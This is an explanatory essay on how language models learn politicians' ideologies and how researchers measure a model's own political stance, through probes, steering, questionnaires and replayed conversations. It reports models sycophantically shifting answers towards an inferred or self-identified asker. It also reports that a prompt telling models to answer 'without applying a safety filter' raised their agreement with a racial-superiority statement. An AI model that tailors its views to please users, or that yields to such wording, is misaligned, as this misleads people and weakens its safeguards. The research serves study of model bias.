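# A language model's own political stance and its knowledge of other people's ideologies

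## How a language model comes to write in many political voices

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting how a given text is likely to continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about politics in several ways. A user might ask what Rand Paul thinks of gun control, then request a short speech on the subject as Ilhan Omar would give it, and finally ask what the model itself thinks.

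Paul has been a Republican senator for Kentucky since 2011, and Omar has represented a Minnesota district in the House as a Democrat since 2019. Someone who knows their long public records can check whether the model has Paul's position right and whether the speech sounds like Omar. There is no such record for checking what the model says about its own view. It may decline to take a side, list arguments for and against, or state an opinion, and it is unclear what would make any of these a correct report. Yet the same program produces all of these answers by the same process, a word or so at a time.

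### Predicting text by people who disagree

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it. To write, the program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the next position. During training, the program computes the same kind of distribution for the next token of an existing document, then adjusts its internal parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

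Nothing in this procedure is specific to politics, but it still teaches a program about Rand Paul and guns because the documents were written by people who disagree with one another. Knowing who wrote a document helps predict what comes next in it.

Andreas makes the point with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, who writes only what he or she believes. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article by an author with coherent beliefs does not. So a program that predicts the next sentence of an article well has to work out from the earlier sentences what sort of author it is dealing with, even though no article carries a label. In symbols, where the sum runs over the possible authors a:

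p(next token | text so far) = Σₐ p(a | text so far) × p(next token | a, text so far)

Suppose an opinion column has reached the words "Congress should respond by", and that liberal columnists continue with "banning" 80% of the time and conservative columnists 10% of the time. If the column is equally likely to come from either camp, the best forecast for "banning" is 45%. If an earlier paragraph attacks the gun lobby in terms that make a liberal author nine times as likely as a conservative one, the best forecast rises to 73%. Training therefore pushes a model to take the columnist's politics into account, because ignoring them makes its forecasts worse.

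A model can also use what a writer says on one topic to predict what they will say on another. Andreas asks what could plausibly follow a sentence that claims to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it, a model needs some idea of what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would believe, although such people are presumably rare in the training data. Political opinions are also correlated. In the United States, a columnist who opposes background checks for gun buyers is more likely than average to favour tax cuts, so a first paragraph about guns helps the model predict a fifth paragraph on taxes.

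Real political text often does carry a label. Transcripts name the speaker, opinion pieces have bylines, and reporters attribute their quotations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Barack Obama. The same holds for Paul and Omar. Training data also contain much writing about politicians, including news reports, encyclopedia entries and opponents' complaints. A model can therefore learn how politicians talk from their speeches and what they stand for from other people's descriptions of them.

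How well a given model does this has to be tested. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of an author's beliefs and goals, and he opens with a sample in which a model contradicts itself within three sentences. Still, the argument explains why a program that was never given a political task would end up with political knowledge. The simulator view also starts from this argument, and holds that a model imitates whoever would plausibly have written the text and has no standpoint of its own.

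### From base model to assistant

Most companies do not publish the text they train their models on. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process for one family of models. The main training stage, called pre-training, used a collection of about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of it, academic documents about 14%, and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Such a model learns about political speech largely from the English-language web.

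The team sorted the web pages into 24 topics, including politics. To decide how much of each topic to use, it trained many small models on different mixtures, measured how well each model predicted the answers to a set of benchmark tasks, and calculated which mixture would do best. This is a sensible way to build a capable model, but it means that the amount of political writing in the data depends on scores on tasks that have little to do with politics.

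This work produces a base model, a model trained only to predict text. The boundary is less clean in practice. Ettinger and colleagues finished their base model with a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. Given only the question "What do you think of gun control?", a base model may continue with the next question of an opinion survey, or with a forum reply from an irritated deer hunter. Both are reasonable predictions, but neither is much use to someone who wanted an answer.

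The traditional remedy, as Marks and colleagues explain, is to lay out the input as a dialogue. The user's message fills the user's turn, a label marks the start of an "Assistant" turn, and the model predicts the text of that turn. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations before the dialogue. The Assistant behaved helpfully in them, which made a helpful reply the likely continuation of the fifteenth. Current chat products usually begin with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company or developer that runs the product. A system prompt may set a tone, assign a role or put certain topics off limits, and users often cannot see it.

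The model predicts each token from the text that precedes it, and this context includes the system prompt, the user's messages and the Assistant's previous replies. A request to write as Omar works because it changes the context. A user who mentions going to a party convention last summer also changes it, perhaps without meaning to.

Developers do not rely on context alone. In post-training they adjust the model's parameters so that the text of the assistant's turn comes closer to what they want. Olmo 3 went through three steps:

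- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses.
- In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Marks and colleagues regard the Assistant, the character that speaks in the assistant's turn, as one of many personas that a model can produce. After post-training, the "you" in "what do you think?" normally refers to the Assistant, whereas in a base model it could refer to anyone who might plausibly be asked that question. Where the Assistant's political answers come from is a separate question, since post-training starts from a model that can already produce the senator, the congresswoman and the deer hunter.

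### A score for politicians

To test whether a model has learned politicians' positions, researchers need a measure of those positions that does not come from the model. For the United States, they often use DW-NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. *About the project*, a page on Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, describes the procedure as a way of drawing a map. It uses roll-call votes, the recorded yeas and nays of each member of Congress, and places members closer together the more similarly they vote.

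The procedure treats each vote as a choice between two points on the map, one for yea and one for nay. It assumes that members tend to vote for the point closer to their own position, with some random error, and it searches for the positions that best account for the recorded votes. It does not use the wording of the bills or anything members say about them. Through most of American history, the map's main dimension has separated liberals from conservatives. Scores on that dimension run from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

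Rand Paul sits near the conservative end. He has cast 5,141 roll-call votes, according to Voteview's *PAUL, Rand (1963-)*. Akashic's *Rand Paul*, a reference page that draws on Voteview's data, gives him a score of 0.88 for the current Congress.

Omar's score is more surprising, because her public positions place her on the left of her party but her first-term score of -0.296 makes her only the 33rd most liberal of the 58 newly elected House Democrats with a score. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, attributes this to a handful of votes. The most important concerned an emergency spending bill in 2019, when Omar and three allies were the only Democrats to vote with nearly all Republicans against the rest of their party. The scoring procedure does not distinguish between members who oppose a bill as too left-wing and those who oppose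 it as not left-wing enough, so it moved all four towards the Republicans. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, show that a model that allows for such protest votes places this group among the most liberal members of the House. A roll-call score summarises how a politician votes, which is usually but not always a good guide to what she believes, so a language model trained to predict these scores is also trained on the misleading ones.

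### Reading and changing activations

A researcher could ask a model to rate politicians and compare its ratings with their DW-NOMINATE scores, or could examine what the model computes before it answers. The model converts each token of a text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates an update from the list it receives and adds it to that list, number by number. The list that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Inside each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for the word "said" can depend on the name just before it.

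These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They are different for every text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training. Even a small model produces many activations. Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each of these 1,024 heads produces a list of numbers for every token.

A list of numbers is a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the points for conservative speakers tend to lie on one side of that space and the points for liberal speakers on the other, the line from one side to the other is an ideology direction.

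A linear probe is a tool for finding such a direction. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, give a typical recipe. Ask the model for a statement by a named politician, begin the answer with words such as "In 2019, Rand Paul said that", and record the activations of an attention head at that point. Do the same for all 552 politicians with a score for the Congress of 2019 to 2021. Then fit a straight-line relation between the activations and the scores:

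ŷ = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here x is the list of activations for one politician, ŷ is the predicted DW-NOMINATE score, and θ is a list of weights, one for each number in x. The fitting procedure chooses weights that bring the predictions close to the true scores, with a penalty on large weights. If a head produced only two numbers, say 2 and -1, and the fitted weights were 0.3 and 0.1, the predicted score would be 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5, which indicates a fairly conservative politician. Real heads produce many more numbers, and with so many weights a probe can match the scores it was fitted to partly by luck. Researchers therefore test it on politicians they left out of the fitting.

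The weights θ also define a direction in the space of activations, and this makes a second operation possible. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + α σ θ

α sets the strength and sign of the push, and σ, the standard deviation of the activations, scales it to their normal variation. If scores run from liberal to conservative, a positive α pushes the model towards conservative text and a negative α towards liberal text. Kim and colleagues apply the change at every token the model generates, in the few dozen heads whose probes predict best.

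In the two-number example, with σ equal to 1 and α equal to -5, steering changes the activations from (2, -1) to (0.5, -1.5), and the probe's prediction drops from 0.5 to 0. Arithmetic guarantees that drop, but the model's text may not become less conservative as well. A probe only reads the activations, so a good prediction does not establish that the model uses the direction when it writes. A steering experiment gives more direct evidence because it changes the activations and tests whether the text becomes less conservative.

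All 552 scores used in this method describe politicians, such as Paul and Omar, not the model. If a political scientist can place every member of Congress on a scale from memory, it would be rash to infer from this how she votes. The same caution may apply to a language model. But the political scientist votes separately from her research. When a user asks a chat model for its own view of gun control, its answer comes from the same layers that produced the account of Paul and the speech for Omar, and it may well draw on the same ideology direction. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, a model's accurate representation of other people's ideology implies about its own political leaning.

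## What "the model's ideology" can mean

People can tell how left-wing or right-wing an opinion is without sharing it. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) reports a US survey that tested this with 68 political statements (30 liberal, 30 conservative and 8 centrist). Each participant placed 30 of the 68 on a scale from liberal to conservative. On average, liberal and conservative participants placed the statements in about the same positions, but whether they agreed with a statement depended on their own politics.

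The phrase "the model's ideology" blurs this difference, and it could refer to at least five things.

### Five things with one name

A text has an ideology that a reader can judge without knowing who wrote it. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave models tweets by members of Congress, without naming the members, and asked where each tweet stood on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The same question works for text written by a model. Someone has to score a model's speech or answer in this way before it can count as left-wing.

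Attributed ideology is the position a model ascribes to a person or group. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the names, parties and states of each of the 5,151 possible pairs of US senators and asked which senator was more conservative. The scale they built from the answers correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. ChatGPT does not seem to have been repeating those scores, because it put Bernie Sanders at the liberal extreme, whereas DW-NOMINATE moves him towards the centre for the same reason as Omar.

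Attributed ideology is different from the ideology of a text. If Rand Paul posts a call for shorter prison sentences, a model could reasonably answer "How left-wing is this post?" by calling the post liberal, and answer "How left-wing is Rand Paul?" by calling the senator conservative. Only the second answer is about attributed ideology.

Models also attribute ideologies to their users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reproduces two replies to a request to infer a user's politics from earlier conversation. One described the user as a centrist, based on their attention to health details and scientific evidence. The other declined to guess because the user had not mentioned politics.

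Enacted stance is the position a model expresses while playing a persona assigned by a prompt. A user who asks "What do conservative Republicans think of gun control?" is requesting a description of other people's views, while one who writes "Respond as an American conservative Republican: what do you think of gun control?" is requesting that the model speak as one of them. The two answers may contain the same arguments, but there is some evidence that the model's activations differ.

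*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, for 9,493 common words. It measured how far each word pointed towards "liberal" rather than "conservative", and towards "good" rather than "bad". Without a persona, the two measurements were nearly uncorrelated (0.02). When the prompt assigned a liberal persona, liberal words tended to fall on the good side (0.75). When it assigned a conservative persona, conservative words did (0.79). Without a persona, the model could evidently distinguish liberal from conservative without favouring either.

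"I am a conservative Republican" describes the user and invites the model to attribute an ideology to them, while "You are a conservative Republican" instructs the model to answer as one. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) vary the two separately for this reason in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*.

The default stance is the position the Assistant's answers express, averaged over ordinary prompts that assign no persona and signal no political side. "Write a paragraph about background checks for gun buyers as Ilhan Omar would" elicits an enacted stance. The same request without "as Ilhan Omar would" contributes one data point to the default stance. One answer is not enough to establish that stance, since a person can favour background checks and be conservative about nearly everything else. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) makes a similar distinction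 for texts between a stance, which is specific and variable, and an ideology, which is a stable system of ideas that holds across topics.

Finally, a model can report a position for itself. Spanish pollsters ask voters to place themselves on a scale from 1, the furthest left, to 10, the furthest right. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) put a version of this question to 791 personas, whose replies were part of an enacted stance. If the Assistant answers it with no persona assigned, the number is its self-reported position. Its answer to a policy question, such as "Should the government raise the minimum wage?", contributes instead to its default stance.

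A model's report of its own politics can differ from its default stance. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when users ask about its politics, replies that it holds no political views. Researchers who give it political questionnaires nevertheless tend to find a left lean. The denial and the lean contradict each other only if having an ideology means having beliefs. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a fairly stable pattern in a model's answers and makes no claim about what underlies it. In that sense, a model could have an ideology and still sincerely deny holding any views, if a model can be sincere at all.

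Self-reports are also open to doubt for more general reasons. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict how often they would do things such as drop a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what the models did. Questions about "capable AI agents in general" produced slightly better predictions (0.16). None of these tests concerned political opinions, and self-reports are sometimes informative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. A self-report is a claim about the model's default stance, and it needs checking against the model's answers.

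### Which prompts, and how far from what

For a list of n prompts, the default stance is

D = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

where each y is the position of one answer on a left-right scale. Slant is the difference D - r, where r is a reference point that the researcher chooses. Neither number means much unless the researcher also publishes the list of prompts and the reference point.

Suppose a model's answers score -0.6 on climate, -0.2 on taxes and +0.2 on policing, with negative numbers on the left. Its default stance is the average, -0.2. Someone who left out policing would report -0.4 for the same model. This is a realistic worry because Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing.

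Assigning each y also requires a judgement about political direction. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) warns that even if a model agrees with most of the propositions it sees, its agreement is not left or right in itself, because they point in different political directions.

Deciding which prompts count as neutral is harder. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) offers a practical test, under which a prompt is neutral if a cooperative chatbot would not produce one-sided content by doing what it asks. "Write an essay arguing that immigration harms the economy" fails this test. A prompt from a user who finds the immigration debate exhausting and asks for an explanation of it passes, despite its tone.

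A prompt can pass this test and still suggest who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models survey questions with no information about the asker, and asked which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the answer that Democrats favour 75% of the time. When the question began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the models' own answers moved sharply to the right. An average over prompts that don't identify the asker may therefore partly reflect models adjusting their answers to suit an imagined academic. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that they have no fully neutral baseline, and it is not obvious what one would look like. A baseline can at best be neutral by a published rule. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) recommends reporting the baseline together with how far a model's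 stance moves between contexts, which seems sensible.

A model's measured stance also depends on the type of question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that leading models tended to agree most with left-wing parties on a Swiss policy questionnaire. On 48 real referendum proposals, five of the eight models he compared agreed most with a centrist party. Neither set of prompts is wrong, but a researcher who reports "the default stance" without naming the set could mean either result.

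A model's measured position also depends on the language of the questions. The five models in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) stayed on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, but their exact positions differed between languages.

One response is to vary such details and average over them. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that scores 62 answers on an economic and a social axis. They gave it to each model in 300 sampled configurations, which differed in language, instructions, order of options and several other respects. This makes the estimate much less dependent on one choice of wording, but it still covers only those 62 statements, which have hardly changed since 2001.

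The same answers can count as left-leaning or right-leaning depending on the reference point. A default stance of -0.2 is a slant of -0.2 relative to the middle of the scale, but a slant of +0.1, to the right, relative to an electorate centred on -0.3. Debevc and colleagues note that there is no reason to treat the origin of the Political Compass as the average of any real public. They also found that their smallest model scored near the origin because it answered without regard to content, so a score of zero need not indicate moderate opinions.

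How liberal a model looks can depend heavily on the comparison group. The models Aldahoul and colleagues tested looked moderate beside Supreme Court justices and strikingly liberal beside American voters. However, the comparison with justices used court cases and the one with voters used survey questions, so the comparison group may not explain the whole difference. The prompts also told each model to pretend to be a judge or a voter, so the results are, strictly speaking, enacted stances. When the researchers removed that instruction from the survey questions, the answers stayed fairly similar, with an average agreement of about 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

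### Four models that a probe cannot tell apart

A good probe and successful steering don't by themselves let researchers read a model's slant from an ideology direction, as the example below shows with invented numbers. Reading it that way would be convenient, because measuring the default stance takes many prompts and several debatable choices.

Positions run from -1 to 1, as DW-NOMINATE scores do, and the reference point is 0. Whenever the model writes, the position its text expresses is

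y = s + b

Here s is the speaker's place on the ideology direction. The offset b covers every influence on the text that does not pass through that direction. For example, post-training might have taught the Assistant to mention gun deaths whenever guns come up, and this habit could make its answers more liberal without changing s. Two senators with known positions have s = -0.5 and s = +0.5. Now consider four models:

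- In Model 1, the Assistant has s = 0 and b = 0.
- In Model 2, the Assistant has s = -0.4 and b = 0. It sits on the ideology direction where a fairly liberal senator would.
- In Model 3, the Assistant has s = 0, but b = -0.4 whenever it speaks for itself.
- In Model 4, the Assistant has s = 0, and b = -0.4 for every voice the model produces, including the senators.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
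|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe readings for the two senators | -0.5, +0.5 | -0.5, +0.5 | -0.5, +0.5 | -0.5, +0.5 |
| Assistant's ordinary answers | 0 | -0.4 | -0.4 | -0.4 |
| Assistant's answers after steering by +0.3 | +0.3 | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| Probe reading while the Assistant speaks for itself | 0 | -0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant's answers with s set to 0 | 0 | 0 | -0.4 | -0.4 |
| Speeches written as the two senators | -0.5, +0.5 | -0.5, +0.5 | -0.5, +0.5 | -0.9, +0.1 |

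A probe trained on the senators reads s, and the senators have the same s in all four models, so the probe is equally accurate in each. Steering adds 0.3 to s, which moves the Assistant's answers by 0.3 in each. The probe's accuracy and the size of the steering effect therefore can't distinguish Model 1, which has no slant, from the other three, which are slanted. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a probe accuracy of up to 0.90 in Llama 3.1 8B and steering that reliably moved the model's test answers, but those two results alone fit any column of the table.

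The Assistant's ordinary answers are enough to single out Model 1, but they don't show the source of the slant in the other three. While the Assistant speaks for itself, the probe reads -0.4 in Model 2 and 0 in Models 3 and 4. Setting s to 0, a form of ablation, removes the slant from Model 2 but doesn't change it in Models 3 and 4.

To tell Model 3 from Model 4, the researcher has to ask each model to write speeches as the two senators. Model 4 writes them at -0.9 and +0.1, so the liberal sounds like a radical and the conservative like a moderate. The speeches are still 1.0 apart, so a test that checked only whether the conservative's speech was further right would miss the problem.

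The source of the slant matters to a developer who wants to correct it. Steering the Assistant by +0.4 would bring the ordinary answers of Models 2, 3 and 4 to 0. In Model 2 this removes the cause of the slant. In Model 3 it places the Assistant at +0.4 on the ideology direction, where a fairly conservative senator would be, and the answers reach 0 only because the old habit offsets the steering. The two might well not cancel out on a topic where the habit is weaker.

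In a real model, the two influences may not combine by simple addition, and a probe may measure something that only correlates with ideology, such as party membership. Setting s to 0 is also neutral only if 0 on the direction corresponds to the political centre. If centrist speakers have a different value, ablation pushes the text to one side.

Errors in scoring are another difficulty. Suppose a judge places every text 0.4 too far left. Model 1's answers would then score -0.4 and its senators' speeches -0.9 and +0.1, exactly the results for Model 4. Fu and colleagues, who used three language models as judges, focused on how far answers shifted between conditions and assumed that any steady error in the judging would cancel out. That assumption is reasonable for a shift, but a default stance is a level, so the error remains. Researchers can check for it by having the judges score texts with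 known positions.

### A slant without political knowledge

Suppose a fifth model has s = 0 for both senators and for everyone else, but b = -0.4 when the Assistant speaks for itself. A probe trained on the senators would detect no ideological difference between them. The model writes the same moderate speech for each senator and cannot identify the more conservative one. Its own answers are still as far left as those of Models 2, 3 and 4.

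A developer might train a small model on thousands of arguments for rent control and a higher minimum wage, none of which mentions a politician or a party. The model could learn to give such arguments without learning who else gives them. Training a stance into a model is feasible. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) examined two models called Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT and found that their policy recommendations mostly matched their names. Writing one-sided recommendations does not require the ability to place senators on a left-right scale, though both models may have been able to do so.

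A habit with no political content can look like a political stance. Debevc and colleagues note that a model that agreed with every statement could land near an edge of the Political Compass, because agreement counts as a political answer on the test. In Barmettler's experiment, Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 Swiss proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at about the same rate. On a ballot of mostly progressive proposals, the same habit would look conservative.

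Some people are like the fifth model. A voter can support every increase in the minimum wage and have no idea where Rand Paul stands on anything. A pollster could still learn which way she leans by asking her about policies. Likewise, if a probe finds no ideology direction in a model, that isn't evidence that the model's own answers are neutral.

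## What models say when no one else's view is asked for

Most research on the politics of language models is done by polling the models about policies. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports one such study, in which Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several widely used models a candidate test from the 2022 Danish election. All the models came out at or to the left of the centre.

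Many of the prompts in this research contain something that an ordinary question about politics does not, such as a role to play or a fixed set of answers. Methods that use these prompts may measure something other than the model's default stance.

### Voting as a member of Congress

In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) described 495 bills from 2023 and 2024 to 31 models and asked for a vote on each. They then placed the models and 551 American legislators on the same two dimensions, using a method closely related to DW-NOMINATE. On the main left-right dimension, the models fell between the two parties. On the second dimension, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights, the median model was more liberal than 86% of the Democrats in Congress.

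The prompt began "Pretend that you are a member of the United States House of Representatives" and gave no party. A model could vote as a typical Democrat, as a typical Republican, or as whichever member it associates with the bill. Its votes therefore appear to be an enacted stance, that of an unspecified politician. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid personas in *Beyond partisan leaning* for a similar reason, warning that simulated ones may introduce artificial framing effects.

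Aldahoul and colleagues are fairly open about the problem. They define ideology functionally, so that it covers only behaviour. In a revised version of the study, with 43 models, they describe a model as having a family of conditional response distributions, meaning that each way of asking has its own spread of likely answers. That seems right, and it means that the House member's answers and the Assistant's answers are two members of the family. A result about one is evidence about the other only if the two are similar.

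The revision uses 92 survey questions to test whether the lean comes from telling the model to pretend to be a US voter. Removing that instruction changed the answers no more than rewording it did, such as replacing "pretend" with "imagine" (agreement was about 0.7 in both cases). Agreement was still more than 0.6 when the model was asked to answer "as an LLM". This is good evidence that the role does not produce the lean in the survey answers.

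This check is weaker evidence about models that often take no stance, because the averages cover only the 33 models that took a stance on at least half of the questions under every wording and leave out ten others. More importantly, the check covers survey questions but not bills, where the roles seem to matter. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted as a legislator and among the most liberal when it answered as a voter. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was the most conservative on Supreme Court cases in the first version of the study and one of the most liberal in the revision. The cases, answer options and scaling method changed between versions, but the model did not.

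A model's place in the middle of Congress is also poor evidence that its views are moderate, because voting at random would tend to put it there too. The typical model split its votes on court cases roughly 55 to 45 between the two camps, and its votes on bills were also divided, though less evenly. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a bill or a case rarely makes its political direction obvious.

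The direction is easier to see on the survey questions, where every model fell on the Democratic side of the scale. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The lean was largest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

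### Replaying real conversations

A model's default stance is the one it shows in response to ordinary prompts. Aldahoul and colleagues come closest to measuring it in the part of their study that assigns the models no role. They took 1,019 real political conversations between people and ChatGPT and put the users' questions to five other models. Three language models then rated each answer as conservative, neutral or liberal, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the majority ratings for the 883 conversations that all three rated.

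| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |

Every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, so the lean is not just a product of survey questions. But most answers were neutral, so the lean is much milder than the survey results suggested. GPT-4o, which the survey placed to the left of the average strong Democrat, is closely related to the models in the table's least liberal row.

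I would not lean hard on the exact percentages, were this a matter of betting.

The judges agreed with one another only modestly (0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance). Real users' questions are also not always neutral. The set includes 66 prompts about alternate histories in which the Nazis do well. The judges called about 59% of Grok's replies to these prompts conservative, which works out to about a third of all its conservative answers. These replies are weak evidence of Grok's default stance, because users asked for the stories.

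Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which human readers, both Republicans and Democrats, also perceived a left-leaning slant in what models wrote on contentious topics. Perceived slant depends partly on the reader, but because members of both parties perceived it, Republican suspicion is a less likely explanation.

### Centrist by comparison, left by item

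Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They report that the models effectively perceive their default stance as centrist, although their answers to the individual statements place them on the libertarian left.

The second half of this is well supported. For each statement, the researchers took the model's most probable answer and checked whether it moved the score towards the libertarian left. Answers chosen without regard to the statements would do that half the time. Gemma 3 27B's answers did so on 71% of the economic statements and 70% of the social ones, and Qwen3 32B's on 67% and 69%.

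The models' own political stance is an inference, because nobody asked them where they stood. The researchers told each model to answer as a centrist and found that the results resembled its answers with no persona. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of libertarian-left answers changed little (64% and 71%), but the answers became less emphatic. "Strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21% of its economic answers and from 57% to 26% of its social answers.

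This could mean that the model's idea of a centrist resembles its own default stance, or that the word "centrist" merely makes it tone down its answers. The questionnaire may also be the cause, because it scores rejecting a statement of racial superiority as libertarian, and most centrists presumably reject that statement too.

A direct question would be better, but the answers can be hard to interpret. When the personas in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* placed themselves on the Spanish scale from 1 to 10, 41% of one set chose exactly 5, compared with 17% of the other set and 22% of Spanish survey respondents. Respondents might choose 5 because they hold moderate views or because they have nothing to base an answer on.

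### Removing the option not to answer

Political questionnaires usually force a choice, which can produce a stance the model would not otherwise express. Debevc and colleagues end the prompt with a list of answer keys, such as A to D, measure the probability of each key as the next token, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model would begin its reply with one of the keys 2% of the time and with a polite refusal 98% of the time. The rescaled result would reflect only the 2% and leave out the refusals.

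The order of the options also affects the score. A model that always picked the first option, whatever the statement, would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from -10 to 10. Debevc and colleagues cancel out this effect by reversing the options and the keys. Many earlier studies used a single version of the prompt.

In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues compared the Political Compass test to a spinning arrow. Barmettler cites their paper for the finding that results on the test change with the wording of the prompt. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites Röttger's group for the finding that models answer differently in open-ended conversation.

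Later work suggests that models' political scores are more stable than they had seemed. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models on three questionnaires and found nearly all of them on the libertarian left. Differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in scores, while prompt phrasing explained less than 2%. Debevc and colleagues also let models write a free answer in English before choosing an option. If forced choice had created the lean, this should have weakened it, but scores moved about 0.7 points further in the left and libertarian directions. However, only 12 prompt configurations per model allowed an exact comparison, and the shift was not clearly different from zero.

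Wording can still seriously distort answers to particular statements. One variant told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this raised agreement with the racial-superiority statement by an average of 1.32 steps, on a scale where "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" are three steps apart. The increase probably reflects the instruction rather than the models' views on race.

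Language has a smaller but persistent effect, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points in the study by Debevc and colleagues. Gemma 3 12B has an average economic score of -2.73, so a shift of that size leaves it on the left. Comparisons between models are less stable. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* ranked five models in pairs, and four or five of the ten rankings reversed when the questions were in Spanish or French rather than English. The same paper cites a study by Weeber and colleagues that found almost no differences across five Western European languages, so the effect also seems to depend on the questionnaire.

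### Answering a questionnaire and voting in a referendum

The models in Barmettler's Swiss study looked left-wing on a questionnaire but mostly centrist on real referendum proposals, so a political lean found with one test may not appear in another. Barmettler compared 66 models' answers to Smartvote, a questionnaire for voters and candidates, with those of 184 elected members of parliament. He also compared eight flagship models' votes on 48 proposals that the Swiss had decided between 2021 and 2026 with the parties' official recommendations.

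For each model, he correlated the parties' left-right positions with the model's agreement with them. On the Smartvote questionnaire the average correlation was -0.77, so agreement fell steadily towards the right. On the referendums the average was +0.34, but no single model's correlation was clearly different from zero. On Smartvote, the models agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with the centrist party Die Mitte (by 4 percentage points), but on the referendums they agreed much more with Die Mitte (by 22).

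Barmettler sums this up as progressive in principle and centrist in practice. The results do differ between the two instruments, but it is less clear that the difference is one of principle versus practice. Smartvote's questions cover quite specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. They came with arguments for and against, while the main referendum test used only a short official summary. Smartvote also allowed four answers, while the referendums allowed two.

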